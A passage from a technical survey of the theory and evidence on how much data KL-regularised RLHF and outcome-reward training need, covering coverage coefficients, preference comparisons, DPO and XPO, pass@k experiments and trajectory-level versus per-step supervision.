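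The first stage has to estimate every reward to within 1/η. The resulting policy gives every response a probability within a constant factor of its final probability, so the second stage collects scores where accuracy matters. D² is not multiplied by 1/ε, so poor coverage increases the number of samples needed only in the first stage.

Whether the upper and lower bounds match depends on D². With η = 10 and ε = 0.001, the second stage takes 10 million queries, and the first stage takes no more than that only if D² is at most 100. For the hard family above, D² is 1,443 and the first stage would take about 144 million queries, far more than the simple learner needs. In the 20-token task, D² is about 525,000, because the class contains reward functions that differ only on two strings the base model almost never produces. The coverage coefficient C_cov is at most 1,000 in the same task, because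 it measures coverage of only the optimal policy.

Later work assumes less about the base model. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the extra coverage assumption for learners that collect their own data. Its algorithms favour responses whose reward might still be high, and their regret, measured by J_β, grows like a power of log T instead of like √T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reaches regret of order log T without deliberate exploration. The learner samples from the policy that looks best so far, which works because the penalty keeps every candidate for the optimal policy within a bounded ratio of the base model. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

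The faster rate holds for both directions of the KL divergence. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, study the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is large mainly when a policy drops responses that the base model gives. They obtain a 1/ε rate from a fixed dataset if the base model covers the optimal policy. With this penalty too, the rate goes back to 1/ε² when the regularisation is weak.

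### Accuracy relative to which optimum?

All these results measure error against the best value of J_β, but the policy that maximises J_β may earn much less than the best raw reward. In the hard family with η = 10, that policy, even when computed from the true rewards, can fall short of the best average reward by up to 0.028. This gap is 28 times as large as the error of a learner that comes within 0.001 of the best J_β.

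*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines one error for raw reward and another for the regularised objective. Even the raw-reward error compares the learned policy with the regularised optimum, not the policy that earns the most reward.

A short calculation links the two goals. If π̂ is within ε′ of the best value of J_β, then

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) + ε′,

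where π⋆ maximises the raw reward. This holds because π⋆ is one of the policies that the regularised optimum has to beat, and subtracting a penalty never raises a score. To guarantee a raw shortfall of at most ε, one can make both terms ε/2. This requires

β = ε / (2 · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref)),

so η grows like 1/ε, and η · log N / ε grows like 1/ε².

Suppose the divergence is 6.9, as it is for a policy that always answers correctly in the 20-token task. For ε = 0.001, β must then be about 0.00007, so η is about 13,800. The second expression in the lower bound is now the smaller, and with ε′ = 0.0005 it gives on the order of 4 billion queries.

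The calculation overestimates the data needed if the best response is clearly better than the rest. In the 20-token task, lowering β only slightly, from 0.087 to 0.072, cuts the regularised optimum's error rate from 1% to 0.1%. The 1/ε² rate returns when the learner must distinguish the best response from others that are almost as good.

The faster rate fully benefits a developer who values closeness to the base model for its own sake, perhaps to preserve fluent writing. It gives no guarantee for the many recipes for training reasoning models that omit the KL penalty.

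### What one comparison reveals

The bounds so far assume that each query returns a score. People can supply scores directly: in NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, labellers rate responses for helpfulness, correctness and three other attributes. More often, they choose between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by a gap g wins the comparison with probability

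σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

The formula depends only on the gap in reward between two responses, so comparisons give no information about the absolute level of reward. The formula also fixes the unit of reward, so a gap of 10 always means that the better response loses about once in 22,000 comparisons.

The slope of this curve determines how much a comparison reveals about the gap:

σ′(g) = σ(g) · (1 − σ(g)).

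The logistic function's derivative, σ′(g), equals ¼ at g = 0 and is close to e⁻ᵍ for large g. For small δ, the divergence between the outcomes for gaps g and g + δ is about ½ · δ² · σ′(g), so the information a comparison gives about the gap also falls exponentially for large g. The following table uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to give lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed to tell whether a response beats a fixed alternative by g or by g + 1, with both error probabilities below 5%.

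| Gap g | Chance of winning at g | Chance of winning at g + 1 | Comparisons needed, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 73.1% | 15 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 53 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 99.75% | 910 |
| 10 | 99.9955% | 99.9983% | 134,000 |

An excellent response and a good one both beat a terrible one almost every time, so comparing each with the terrible one reveals little about which of the two is better. If the tester compares them directly, the first row applies.

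*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factors in earlier guarantees to this slope. The usual proof first bounds the error in the predicted chances of winning, then divides by the slope σ′ to bound the error in reward. If rewards span a range R_max, the division can multiply the error by about exp(R_max). Zhao, Ye and colleagues' upper bound for comparisons has such a factor. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the number of comparisons in both stages of their algorithm grows by a factor of exp(B). For B = 10, that factor is about 22,000, which raises a requirement on the order of 10 million comparisons to about 220 billion.

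Their lower bound for comparisons has the same form as the one for scores and contains no exponential factor. All gaps in its hard family are below ¼, so each comparison is about as informative as possible. The two bounds therefore do not settle whether the exponential factor is necessary, and Chen, Chen and colleagues report that earlier authors had conjectured it might be.

### Choosing better opponents

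For a fixed dataset, the factor can be unavoidable. If the data compare a response only with an alternative that is about 10 units worse, the last row of the table applies to every method of analysis. A learner can also fail on fixed data even when its estimates are good on average. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) studied this for rewards that are linear in known features. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the true rewards, but a policy trained on them can still fail. This failure is due to the method, because a pessimistic version that lowers its reward estimates where data are thin succeeds with the same comparisons, provided they cover the right responses.

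*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) bases part of its answer on turning comparisons into scores. The learner fixes a baseline response, compares another response with it k times, and records the share of wins w. Then log(w/(1 − w)) estimates the reward gap g with a standard error of about 1/√(k · σ′(g)), where σ is the logistic function. Any algorithm that tolerates small errors in its scores can use these estimates. A standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons if the two responses are equally good, about 510 for a gap of 1 and about 15,000 for a gap of 5. Learning from comparisons therefore takes only moderately more data than learning from scores, provided that the baseline is similar in quality to the responses being judged.

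Chen, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm, SE-POPO, that finds such a baseline as it learns. In each interval, every comparison pairs a response from the policy in training with one from a fixed opponent, which is at first the base model. Training aims to maximise the policy's chance of beating the opponent, and at the end of the interval the trained policy becomes the next opponent.

A weak opponent is still useful for the first step. If the optimal policy beats it almost every time, then a policy that wins nearly as often must be better than the opponent by at least some constant amount. About R_max such steps bring the opponent close to the optimum. For responses that beat the opponent by at most 1, the shortfall in reward is at most 20 · R_max times the shortfall in the chance of winning, so the exponential conversion disappears. The total number of comparisons is of order

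d · R_max⁷ · log |F| / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The error here is in raw reward, and β has to shrink faster than 1/√T, which fits the return of the 1/ε² rate. The main theorem assumes that the chance of winning is linear in d known features, and an appendix extends the result to more general classes.

This refutes the conjecture that a learner that chooses its own comparisons cannot avoid the exponential factor. But ignoring constants, the new polynomial, R_max^7, becomes smaller than exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21, where the worst response beats the best about once in 2 billion comparisons. At R_max = 10, the polynomial is 10 million and the exponential is about 22,000. Guarantees with a larger multiple of R_max in the exponent exceed the polynomial at a smaller R_max.

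Greedy sampling also has guarantees for preferences that no reward function can describe, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports that, with the KL penalty in the objective, the rates for such preferences are the same as for Bradley–Terry preferences: log T online and 1/ε from fixed data.

### What a reward model can and cannot replace

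Lambert describes the reward model as replacing the environment, except that the developer trains it on preferences and can change it. Once the reward model is fixed, its scores are computed from the human labels and whatever the network had learned before. Zhao, Ye and colleagues' lower bound on comparisons therefore still applies to the human labels, even if the developer queries the reward model a billion times.

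In the 20-token task, suppose people compare 300 pairs of strings from the base model. There is a 55% chance that none contains the correct string. The labels then provide no evidence in its favour, and searching all 1,048,576 strings with the fitted reward model can't make up for the missing evidence. If a program checks the answers instead, every query returns the true reward, so there is no longer a distinction between labels and queries.

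Aouad and colleagues derive an explicit ceiling on what a fixed number of labels can achieve. In their model, every possible response has an independent reward drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s. (They write σ for it.) Each prompt makes a random share p of all responses admissible. People compare M pairs that someone chose without knowing the rewards or the later prompt, and the trained policy may diverge from the base model by at most K nats. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

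s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives the limits from M and K separately. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for the prompt. Any response outside the comparisons has only an average expected reward, so the policy can do no better than the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of k independent Gaussian rewards exceeds their mean by at most s · √(2 · log k), and the extra 1 in the formula allows for choosing an average response. The limit from K holds because the base model chooses its response independently of the rewards. A policy that diverges from the base model by only K nats can't depend on the rewards strongly enough to gain more than s · √(2K). Both limits hold regardless of how the developer fits the reward model or optimises against it.

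With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, for example, the ceiling from the labels is about 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to about 4.2, and doubling it from 3.6 would take about 65 trillion comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the divergence beyond 6.4 nats cannot raise the ceiling further, and may lower the true reward if the policy exploits errors in the reward model. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a divergence budget that grows in proportion to log(pM).

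The assumption that rewards are independent is strong. It means that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, whereas developers use reward models because they generalise. With a linear reward class, for instance, a learner can estimate the rewards of responses that nobody has compared. The formula therefore does not set a limit for every reward model.

Aouad and colleagues also tested whether the dependence on M holds for reward models that do generalise. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs in place of human judges, then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they used the small model to choose among up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest average gain as judged by the large model.

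For the smallest model, a curve of the form a + b · √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, and a curve linear in log M explained 99.0%. Curves linear in √M and in M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. Steeply diminishing returns are therefore well supported, but the exact form is less certain. With noisy labels, the log M curve fitted the smallest model slightly better than the √(log M) curve did. For the larger models, the √(log M) curve fitted better when the labels had no noise.

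Both the theorem and the experiment concern pairs chosen in advance. A developer can also collect new comparisons on responses from the partly trained policy, as Zhao, Ye and colleagues' algorithm does in its second stage. Their lower bound also covers this case, because it applies even when the learner chooses each pair of responses after seeing all earlier labels.

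## Can reward training find answers that the base model almost never gives?

Even a learner that chooses its comparisons adaptively has to generate the responses to be compared. Most training recipes sample them from the current model, which starts as the base model. Theorists call this passive exploration because the recipe doesn't favour responses that would give the learner new information.

### Two responses and 134,000 comparisons

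Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular way to train on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The closed form of the regularised optimum implies

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · log [π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β · log [π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)],

so every policy encodes the reward differences under which it would be optimal. DPO adjusts the policy until these differences predict the recorded preferences. Online DPO does this in rounds. It fits the policy to all comparisons so far, samples two responses from the result, obtains a preference between them and adds it to the data.

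Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can fail on a prompt with only two possible responses when the base model gives the better one a tiny probability. If β is below about 0.087, then after any number of rounds up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)), there is a constant probability that every policy so far falls short of the best J_β by at least 1/8. With β = 0.01, this covers the first 134,000 rounds. In almost every round, the learner draws the inferior response twice and compares it with itself.

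If the better response has a reward higher by 1, a learner that compared the two directly would need only 11 comparisons to identify it 95% of the time. The failure is therefore a shortcoming of the algorithm. Foster and colleagues give the general form: even with few features and a fixed target accuracy, online DPO needs at least on the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} reward queries.

In the 20-token task with β = 0.1, that is about 957.

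The remedy of Xie and colleagues, called XPO, changes two things. The learner draws one response of each pair from the current policy and the other from the base model. It also adds a term to the DPO objective that lowers the probability of the base model's responses. To see why this helps, suppose that π is the optimal policy for some candidate reward function r. The average of β · log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the base model's responses then equals

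(average reward of the base model under r) − (best value of J_β under r).

Lowering this quantity favours reward functions under which a large improvement over the base model is possible. The learner acts as if such a function were correct, and either finds the improvement or collects evidence against it.

If rewards are linear in d features, XPO needs about d² · log(1/δ)/ε² reward queries, however poorly the base model covers good responses. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of a million queries. Ignoring constants, XPO's query count improves on the lower bound for online DPO only if the coverage coefficient exceeds about a million. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) summarises XPO's rate for general policy classes, which depends on coverability instead of the base model's coverage. Coverability in the 20-token task is 1,048,576,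 so XPO's guarantee there is no better than that of blind search.

### The price in model samples

In the earlier example with 16 candidate strings, the learner needed far fewer reward queries than rollouts. Foster and colleagues prove that this gap is general. Coverage sets a minimum on the number of model samples, but learning from few rewards doesn't require good coverage.

In their framework, the learner can reach the language model only by sampling. Its policies have the form

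π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features. The learner may draw responses from any such policy, including the base model (θ = 0), and sees the features of each response that it draws. It knows nothing about the features of the others. Let Y be the number of possible responses, let rewards differ by at most 1, and let C be the largest coverage coefficient that the class of problems allows. Every algorithm then either makes at least Y/8 reward queries or needs on the order of

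min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C} model samples.

With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, both exponentials equal about 22,000. If C is 1,000, the learner therefore needs either on the order of 1,000 samples or scores for an eighth of all possible responses, which is 131,072 in the 20-token task.

The proof uses a hidden-response problem like the 20-token task. A policy π_θ is unlikely to give the hidden response unless θ points almost exactly in the direction of the true weights. The learner can try directions one by one, but their number grows exponentially with d. It can also sample from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about C draws.

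This bound also applies to XPO, although XPO draws only two responses per round. Its extra term contains the probability π(y | x) itself, whose normalising constant is a sum over all possible responses. That constant cancels in the differences that DPO uses. A learner that has features only for sampled responses can therefore compute the DPO objective but not, in general, XPO's extra term.

### Searching without asking for scores

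SpannerSampling, the algorithm of Foster and colleagues, needs few rewards and a number of samples that is polynomial in the coverage coefficient. It begins by collecting a small, varied set of scored pairs, called a spanner. For each new prompt, the learner

1. draws many pairs of responses from the base model,
2. computes the difference v between the features of the two responses in each pair, and checks whether the pairs already in the spanner cover that direction,
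3. requests scores for the first pair that they don't cover, adds it to the spanner and moves to the next prompt.

The check computes vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the sum of vvᵀ over the pairs collected so far, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible. The result is large if few collected pairs point in the direction of v. Each added pair lowers the result for similar directions, so the size of the spanner stays below a fixed polynomial in d even if the learner examines a billion pairs. The learner draws so many responses that rare ones get into the spanner, but it needs few scores because it requests them only when the result is large.

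Then comes the exploration phase. In each round, the learner

1. fits the reward weights by least squares to all scores so far,
2. sets the estimated reward difference to zero for any pair in a direction that the spanner doesn't cover,
3. tilts the base model by these estimates, draws one response from the tilted model and one from the base model, and requests a score for each.

At the end, the learner returns one of the tilted models at random. To draw a response from a tilted model, it samples from the base model and keeps each response with probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β), which takes about C_cov attempts. The second step prevents this number from growing too large. Without that step, an error in an unexplored direction could make the learner favour responses so rare that it would almost never draw one.

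Apart from logarithmic factors, the two costs are

reward queries ≈ (R_max²/β) · d² / min{ε, β},

model samples ≈ C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · (reward queries)².

The number of reward queries doesn't depend on coverage, and for small ε it grows like 1/(βε), the fast rate of KL-regularised learning. For d = 100, R_max = 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the algorithm needs about 10 million reward queries, compared with about 100 million for XPO. With a coverage coefficient of 1,000, it also needs about 10¹⁹ model samples. This number grows only polynomially but is far too large to be practical, and the paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

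Even after training, the policy still needs on the order of C_cov samples from the base model to produce each answer. The learner has learned to recognise a rare good response, but that response is as rare in the base model as before.

Developers usually change the model's weights instead, and explore with the changed model. Foster and colleagues prove that this can't be computationally efficient in general. If an algorithm draws every response it submits for scoring from some policy π_θ, and needs only polynomially many rewards, its running time can't be polynomial in d and exp(1/β), unlike SpannerSampling's. The result covers online DPO, XPO and every other method that only changes the training objective. The proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness. In the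 hard instances, almost every policy gives an uninformative response nearly all the time, and finding an exception amounts to solving such a puzzle. The limit is on computation, so it doesn't affect XPO's guarantee on reward data.

The learner can need fewer samples if it explores token by token. If a 20-token response has a probability of 1/1,000, spread evenly across its tokens, each token has a probability of about 71%. The optimal policy then gives the whole response 1,000 times the base model's probability, but each token only 1.4 times. A second algorithm in the paper generates continuations from chosen prefixes, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the per-token ratio. It also assumes that a linear model of the next token can represent the optimal policy, which linear rewards don't guarantee.

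### When a wrong answer earns nothing

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a problem closer to training on checkable answers. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is N tokens long, with k options per token. The correct response earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. The model scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of known features. Some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ, as long as all earlier tokens are correct.

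The learner uses a basic policy-gradient update,

w ← w + s · r · ∇ log p_w(y | x),

where w are the model's weights, s is the step size and r is the reward. A wrong rollout has r = 0 and leaves the weights unchanged.

For each prompt, the learner first tries a response from its current policy. If that fails, it draws from an even mixture of the base model and uniform guessing until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of attempts. If the base model gives the correct response with a likelihood of at least α, then an error of ε takes about

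(1/α + 1/ε) / γ² reward queries,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner makes only about 1/γ² mistakes in the whole run, as in classical results on linear classification, and after each one it needs about 1/α attempts to find the correct response. The other term is the number of prompts, 1/(γ²ε), each of which uses at least one query.

For γ = 0.1, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the total is about 110,000. A learner that always samples from the fixed mixture, once per prompt, instead of trying the current policy first, needs about 1/(αεγ²), or 10 million.

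If the base model does no better than guessing, α is k⁻ᴺ, and the same formula gives an infeasible number of queries for long answers. For 20 binary tokens and the same margin, it gives about 105 million. For 128 tokens with 32 options each, 1/α alone is about 10¹⁹³.

### The likelihood quantile

A base model is usually good on some prompts and hopeless on others. The likelihood quantile expresses this with a function of ε:

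Q(ε) is the largest α such that the base model gives the correct response with probability greater than α on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts.

(At a jump in the distribution, α is the limiting value.) Suppose the likelihood is 0.2 on 90% of prompts, 0.001 on 8%, and k⁻ᴺ, the same as random guessing, on the remaining 2%. Then Q(0.05) is 0.001, because the learner can fail on the last 2% and still keep its error within 5%. But Q(0.01) is k⁻ᴺ, because an error of 1% requires success on some of that 2%. With γ = 0.1 and 20 binary tokens, lowering the target error from 5% to 1% raises the number of reward queries from about 100,000 to about 105 million.

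Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm that learns from outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case. If the base model's likelihood quantile drops in this way, every such algorithm needs on the order of 1/(Q(ε) · γ²) queries on some problem, ignoring logarithmic factors. A process reward, which checks each token as the model writes it, avoids the exponential dependence on N.

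The paper also shows that, for some distributions of prompts, better supervised training can't produce a base model with a more useful quantile. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, Q(ε) is no higher than k⁻ᴺ, whatever the training method. With substantially more, ordinary gradient descent on the examples reaches an error of about ε, which leaves little for reward training to improve. This assumes that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Developers train base models mostly on other text, so the result doesn't rule out a useful middle range between these two cases in practice.

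In a synthetic experiment, training with outcome rewards fails to teach a model correct responses that it almost never gives. The experiment has 32 kinds of prompt, and each response has 128 tokens with 32 options per token. After supervised training, the base model's likelihood of the correct response is below 10⁻¹² for four kinds of prompt. Over 4,000 policy-gradient steps with outcome rewards, each using 1,024 prompts, the average likelihood for those four kinds stays at zero and the overall error levels off.

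Simple arithmetic predicts most of this. At one rollout per prompt, about half a million rollouts go to the four hopeless kinds, and the chance that even one of them is correct is below one in a million unless learning from the other 28 kinds first makes correct answers more likely. The design allows little of that learning to carry over, because the vectors that represent the 32 kinds are almost perpendicular to one another. Real mathematics problems have much more in common.

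Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compare Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, using 64 responses per problem. The post-trained model has a higher likelihood quantile for large ε, but below some threshold of ε the estimates for both models are zero. An estimate of zero is weak evidence that a model has almost no chance of success, because a model with a 1% chance would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time.

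### Linear rewards or a single correct answer?

Both theories assume linear structure in known features, but Foster and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, while Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume only that a linear rule produces the correct tokens. This may be why the theories seem to disagree about reward data. The hard instances for function classes showed the same difference. On text, polynomial rates are possible when the values are exactly linear, but an exactly linear policy is not enough, even with a margin.

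With linear rewards, even a bad response's score helps the learner predict the rewards of other responses, but if only one answer is correct, a failed attempt rules out only one string. Exactly linear rewards can describe the 20-token task, but this takes about a million features, so d² is about 10¹², far more than the number of attempts needed to try every string.

Without a KL penalty, the coverage coefficient in the 20-token task is 1,000, which equals 1/α. A learner that can get responses only by sampling from the model therefore needs about 1,000 samples under either theory.

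Reward models fit to human preferences are closer to the linear case because they give graded scores, and a mediocre answer usually scores above a bad one. A checker for mathematics or code that returns only pass or fail is closer to the single-answer case, so the results of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu are the better guide for such tasks.

Their model is harsher than most practice in two ways, though. First, a mathematics checker usually accepts any response that ends in the right answer. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, however many tokens the response contains. The exponential dependence on length is more realistic for formal proofs and long programs, where the whole text has to be right. Second, a program can score responses easily, so the barrier limits computation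 more than the supply of labels. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also call the barrier computational when the queries go to a learned reward model.

### What 256 attempts reveal

Experimenters usually use pass@k to measure the range of problems a model can solve. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. A problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt counts as solved with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is therefore average accuracy, while pass@256 counts almost every problem with p above 1 or 2% as solved.

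*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after training on checkable answers. It tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, with up to k = 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

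A controlled run shows how the difference develops. The team used GRPO without a KL penalty to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
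| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's learning transferred, nearly tripling accuracy on test problems for which it never received a reward. But the transfer made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve, and didn't increase the total number of problems it could solve. Most of the loss in pass@256 came after step 150. From then on, training accuracy rose by 16 points and test accuracy by only 3, so overfitting to the 2,000 training problems may explain part of the loss.

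The size of the run explains why the boundary didn't move outwards. Each step used 128 prompts with eight rollouts each, so 450 steps produced about 460,000 rollouts, or 230 per training problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training on other problems doesn't change that, 230 rollouts have a 2% chance of including a success. A run of this size was therefore unlikely to find answers that 256 samples from the base model miss. The experiment shows a limit of this algorithm and budget, not that more rollouts would fail.

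Sharpening can also make a rare answer rarer. If training lowers the chance of success on a problem from 2% to 0.1%, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%. In the accuracy histograms of Yue and colleagues, more problems have an accuracy near 1 after training, but more also have an accuracy of 0.

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. On a set of coding problems, the trained model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved, and solved one that its starting model had not.

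Lucky guesses could distort such counts, since 1,024 blind guesses at an AIME answer have a 64% chance of including the right one. The team therefore removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for five of six problems (the team set aside a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model did so for four of six. These numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the base model's lead.

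The choice of training algorithm made little difference. After comparable training, six algorithms reached a pass@256 of 67.0 to 69.7% on the test problems, close to the base model's 69.1%. Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, even though the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the base model.

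Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. This fits the theory, in which a demonstration removes the need to search for the answer.

The base model's pass@256 is also more than 40 percentage points above the trained models' pass@1. The trained models therefore still usually fail on their first attempt at most of the problems that the base model can solve in 256 attempts. For this model, reward training could improve accuracy a great deal before the range of problems that the base model can solve became the main constraint.

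### Evidence for new abilities

Some experiments found gains at every k they tested. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the source of several of the trained models that Yue and colleagues evaluated, reports that training raised Mistral-Small-24B's average pass@k on AIME 2024 and another competition by 13 to 30 points for k up to 128. Yue and colleagues' curves for these competitions extend to k = 1,024, so the base model could still overtake the trained one at a larger k, but a lead of at least 13 points up to k = 128 is more than their Qwen models showed.

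The steps before reward training may matter as much as the base model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to an unfinished pre-training checkpoint, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened the model. Across checkpoints, a higher pass@k before reward training generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards, as expected if success depends on the likelihood α.

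*KARL* (2026) trained a model on search tasks, in which it queries outside sources over several steps. After three rounds of training, its best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best score in 16. The paper presents this as evidence that training went beyond sharpening, but sharpening alone could produce the same result. If training raises the chance of success from 5% to 50% on every problem, the trained model solves 75% of problems in two attempts and the base model solves 56% in 16, even though the base model could solve all of them with enough attempts.

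A stricter test is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails to solve with the same large sampling budget. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this test and argues that standard training rarely passes it, because a problem without a correct rollout provides no success to reinforce.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. With more rollouts per problem, it could expect to find rarer correct answers. Success on some problems may also make success on related ones more likely, so an answer that starts with a one-in-a-million chance could become less rare during training.

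*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares many published recipes with their base models and examines ProRL v2, a model from an unusually long training run. The paper measures the balance of problems gained and lost as "net reach", which ranges from −0.006 to 0.018 on a set of 671 harder physics problems and from −0.002 to 0.021 on 276 competition mathematics problems. Some apparent gains come from the limit on response length, because a base model that runs out of tokens fails problems it can solve with a higher limit.

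## What does it cost to see only the final result?

In most of these experiments, a program scored only the finished response. If a response of several thousand tokens fails, the score doesn't show which token was at fault. Theorists call this the credit assignment problem. A process reward addresses it directly by scoring each step or token, but someone has to supply the extra scores.

In the 20-token task, if a checker can test whether a partial response is the beginning of the correct string, the learner can find the string one token at a time. If the first token it submits is wrong, the other option must be right, so either way it can move on to the second. Each reply halves the number of possible strings, so the learner has the whole string after at most 20 queries. With a checker that accepts only complete strings, the learner needs about 524,000 blind guesses on average, or 1,000 rollouts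 if it samples from the base model.

However, a single score per response doesn't always cause such a loss. If the score is the share of matching tokens, 21 queries are enough. The loss depends on how the final score combines each step's contribution.

### When the final score is a sum

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a fixed dataset of trajectories, each of which records the states and actions of one episode with H steps. The only label is the total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Their method picks the per-step reward function whose sums best fit these totals. It then fills in the missing per-step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that expects them. For every policy π, the error in its predicted value is at most of order

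H^(3/2) · √(C_sa · log(|F|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of trajectories and F is the class of reward functions. C_sa compares how often π and the data-collecting policy visit each state and take each action, and is the largest ratio between the two probabilities.

Theorists had expected the data requirement to be much worse, because they thought it depended on the largest ratio between a whole trajectory's probability under the policy and its probability in the data. Suppose a task has 100 steps, with one state and two actions at each step, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always takes the same actions then has a state-action ratio of 2 but a trajectory ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. For an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 14 billion trajectories, ignoring constants. This number is large, but it grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Jia and colleagues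 conclude that if process supervision does better in practice, the algorithms' limitations are the likely reason.

This improvement disappears for text generation. The state contains all earlier tokens, so the last state and action together identify the whole response, and the two ratios are equal. The usual guarantees for per-step rewards depend on the same ratio, so they are equally weak.

The theorem also compares only seeing a total reward with seeing the individual rewards that add up to it. In the 20-token task, those rewards are 0 for the first 19 tokens and the final score for the last one, so seeing them separately gives the learner no extra information. The prefix checker does give extra information, because its reply is the optimal action-value Q⋆ of the latest token. The reduction from 524,000 queries to 20 therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

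Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out what the missing terms cost. They let each step earn between 0 and 1, so a total can reach H. With one label per trajectory, coming within ε of the best total takes on the order of

C_sa · H⁴ / ε² trajectories,

and no method can improve on H⁴/ε² even when C_sa is at most 2. The corresponding lower bound for per-step rewards is H³/ε², so Ren and Xie put the price at one factor of H. For 20 steps and an error of 1, which is 5% of the range, these expressions are 160,000 and 8,000.

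The hard problem has one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions. A rough calculation gives the same rate. To lose less than ε in total, the learner has to detect a difference of about ε/H between the two actions at each step. A single label between 0 and H for the whole trajectory can have noise of order H, so this takes about (H²/ε)² = H⁴/ε² labels. If each step had its own score with noise of order 1, the learner would need only about H²/ε² trajectories in this problem, so the H³/ε² bound must come from harder problems.

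### When every step has to succeed

Ren and Xie also consider an outcome of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, which is the product of the step rewards and not their sum. For any method that learns from n recorded trajectories, the expected shortfall on some problem is at least

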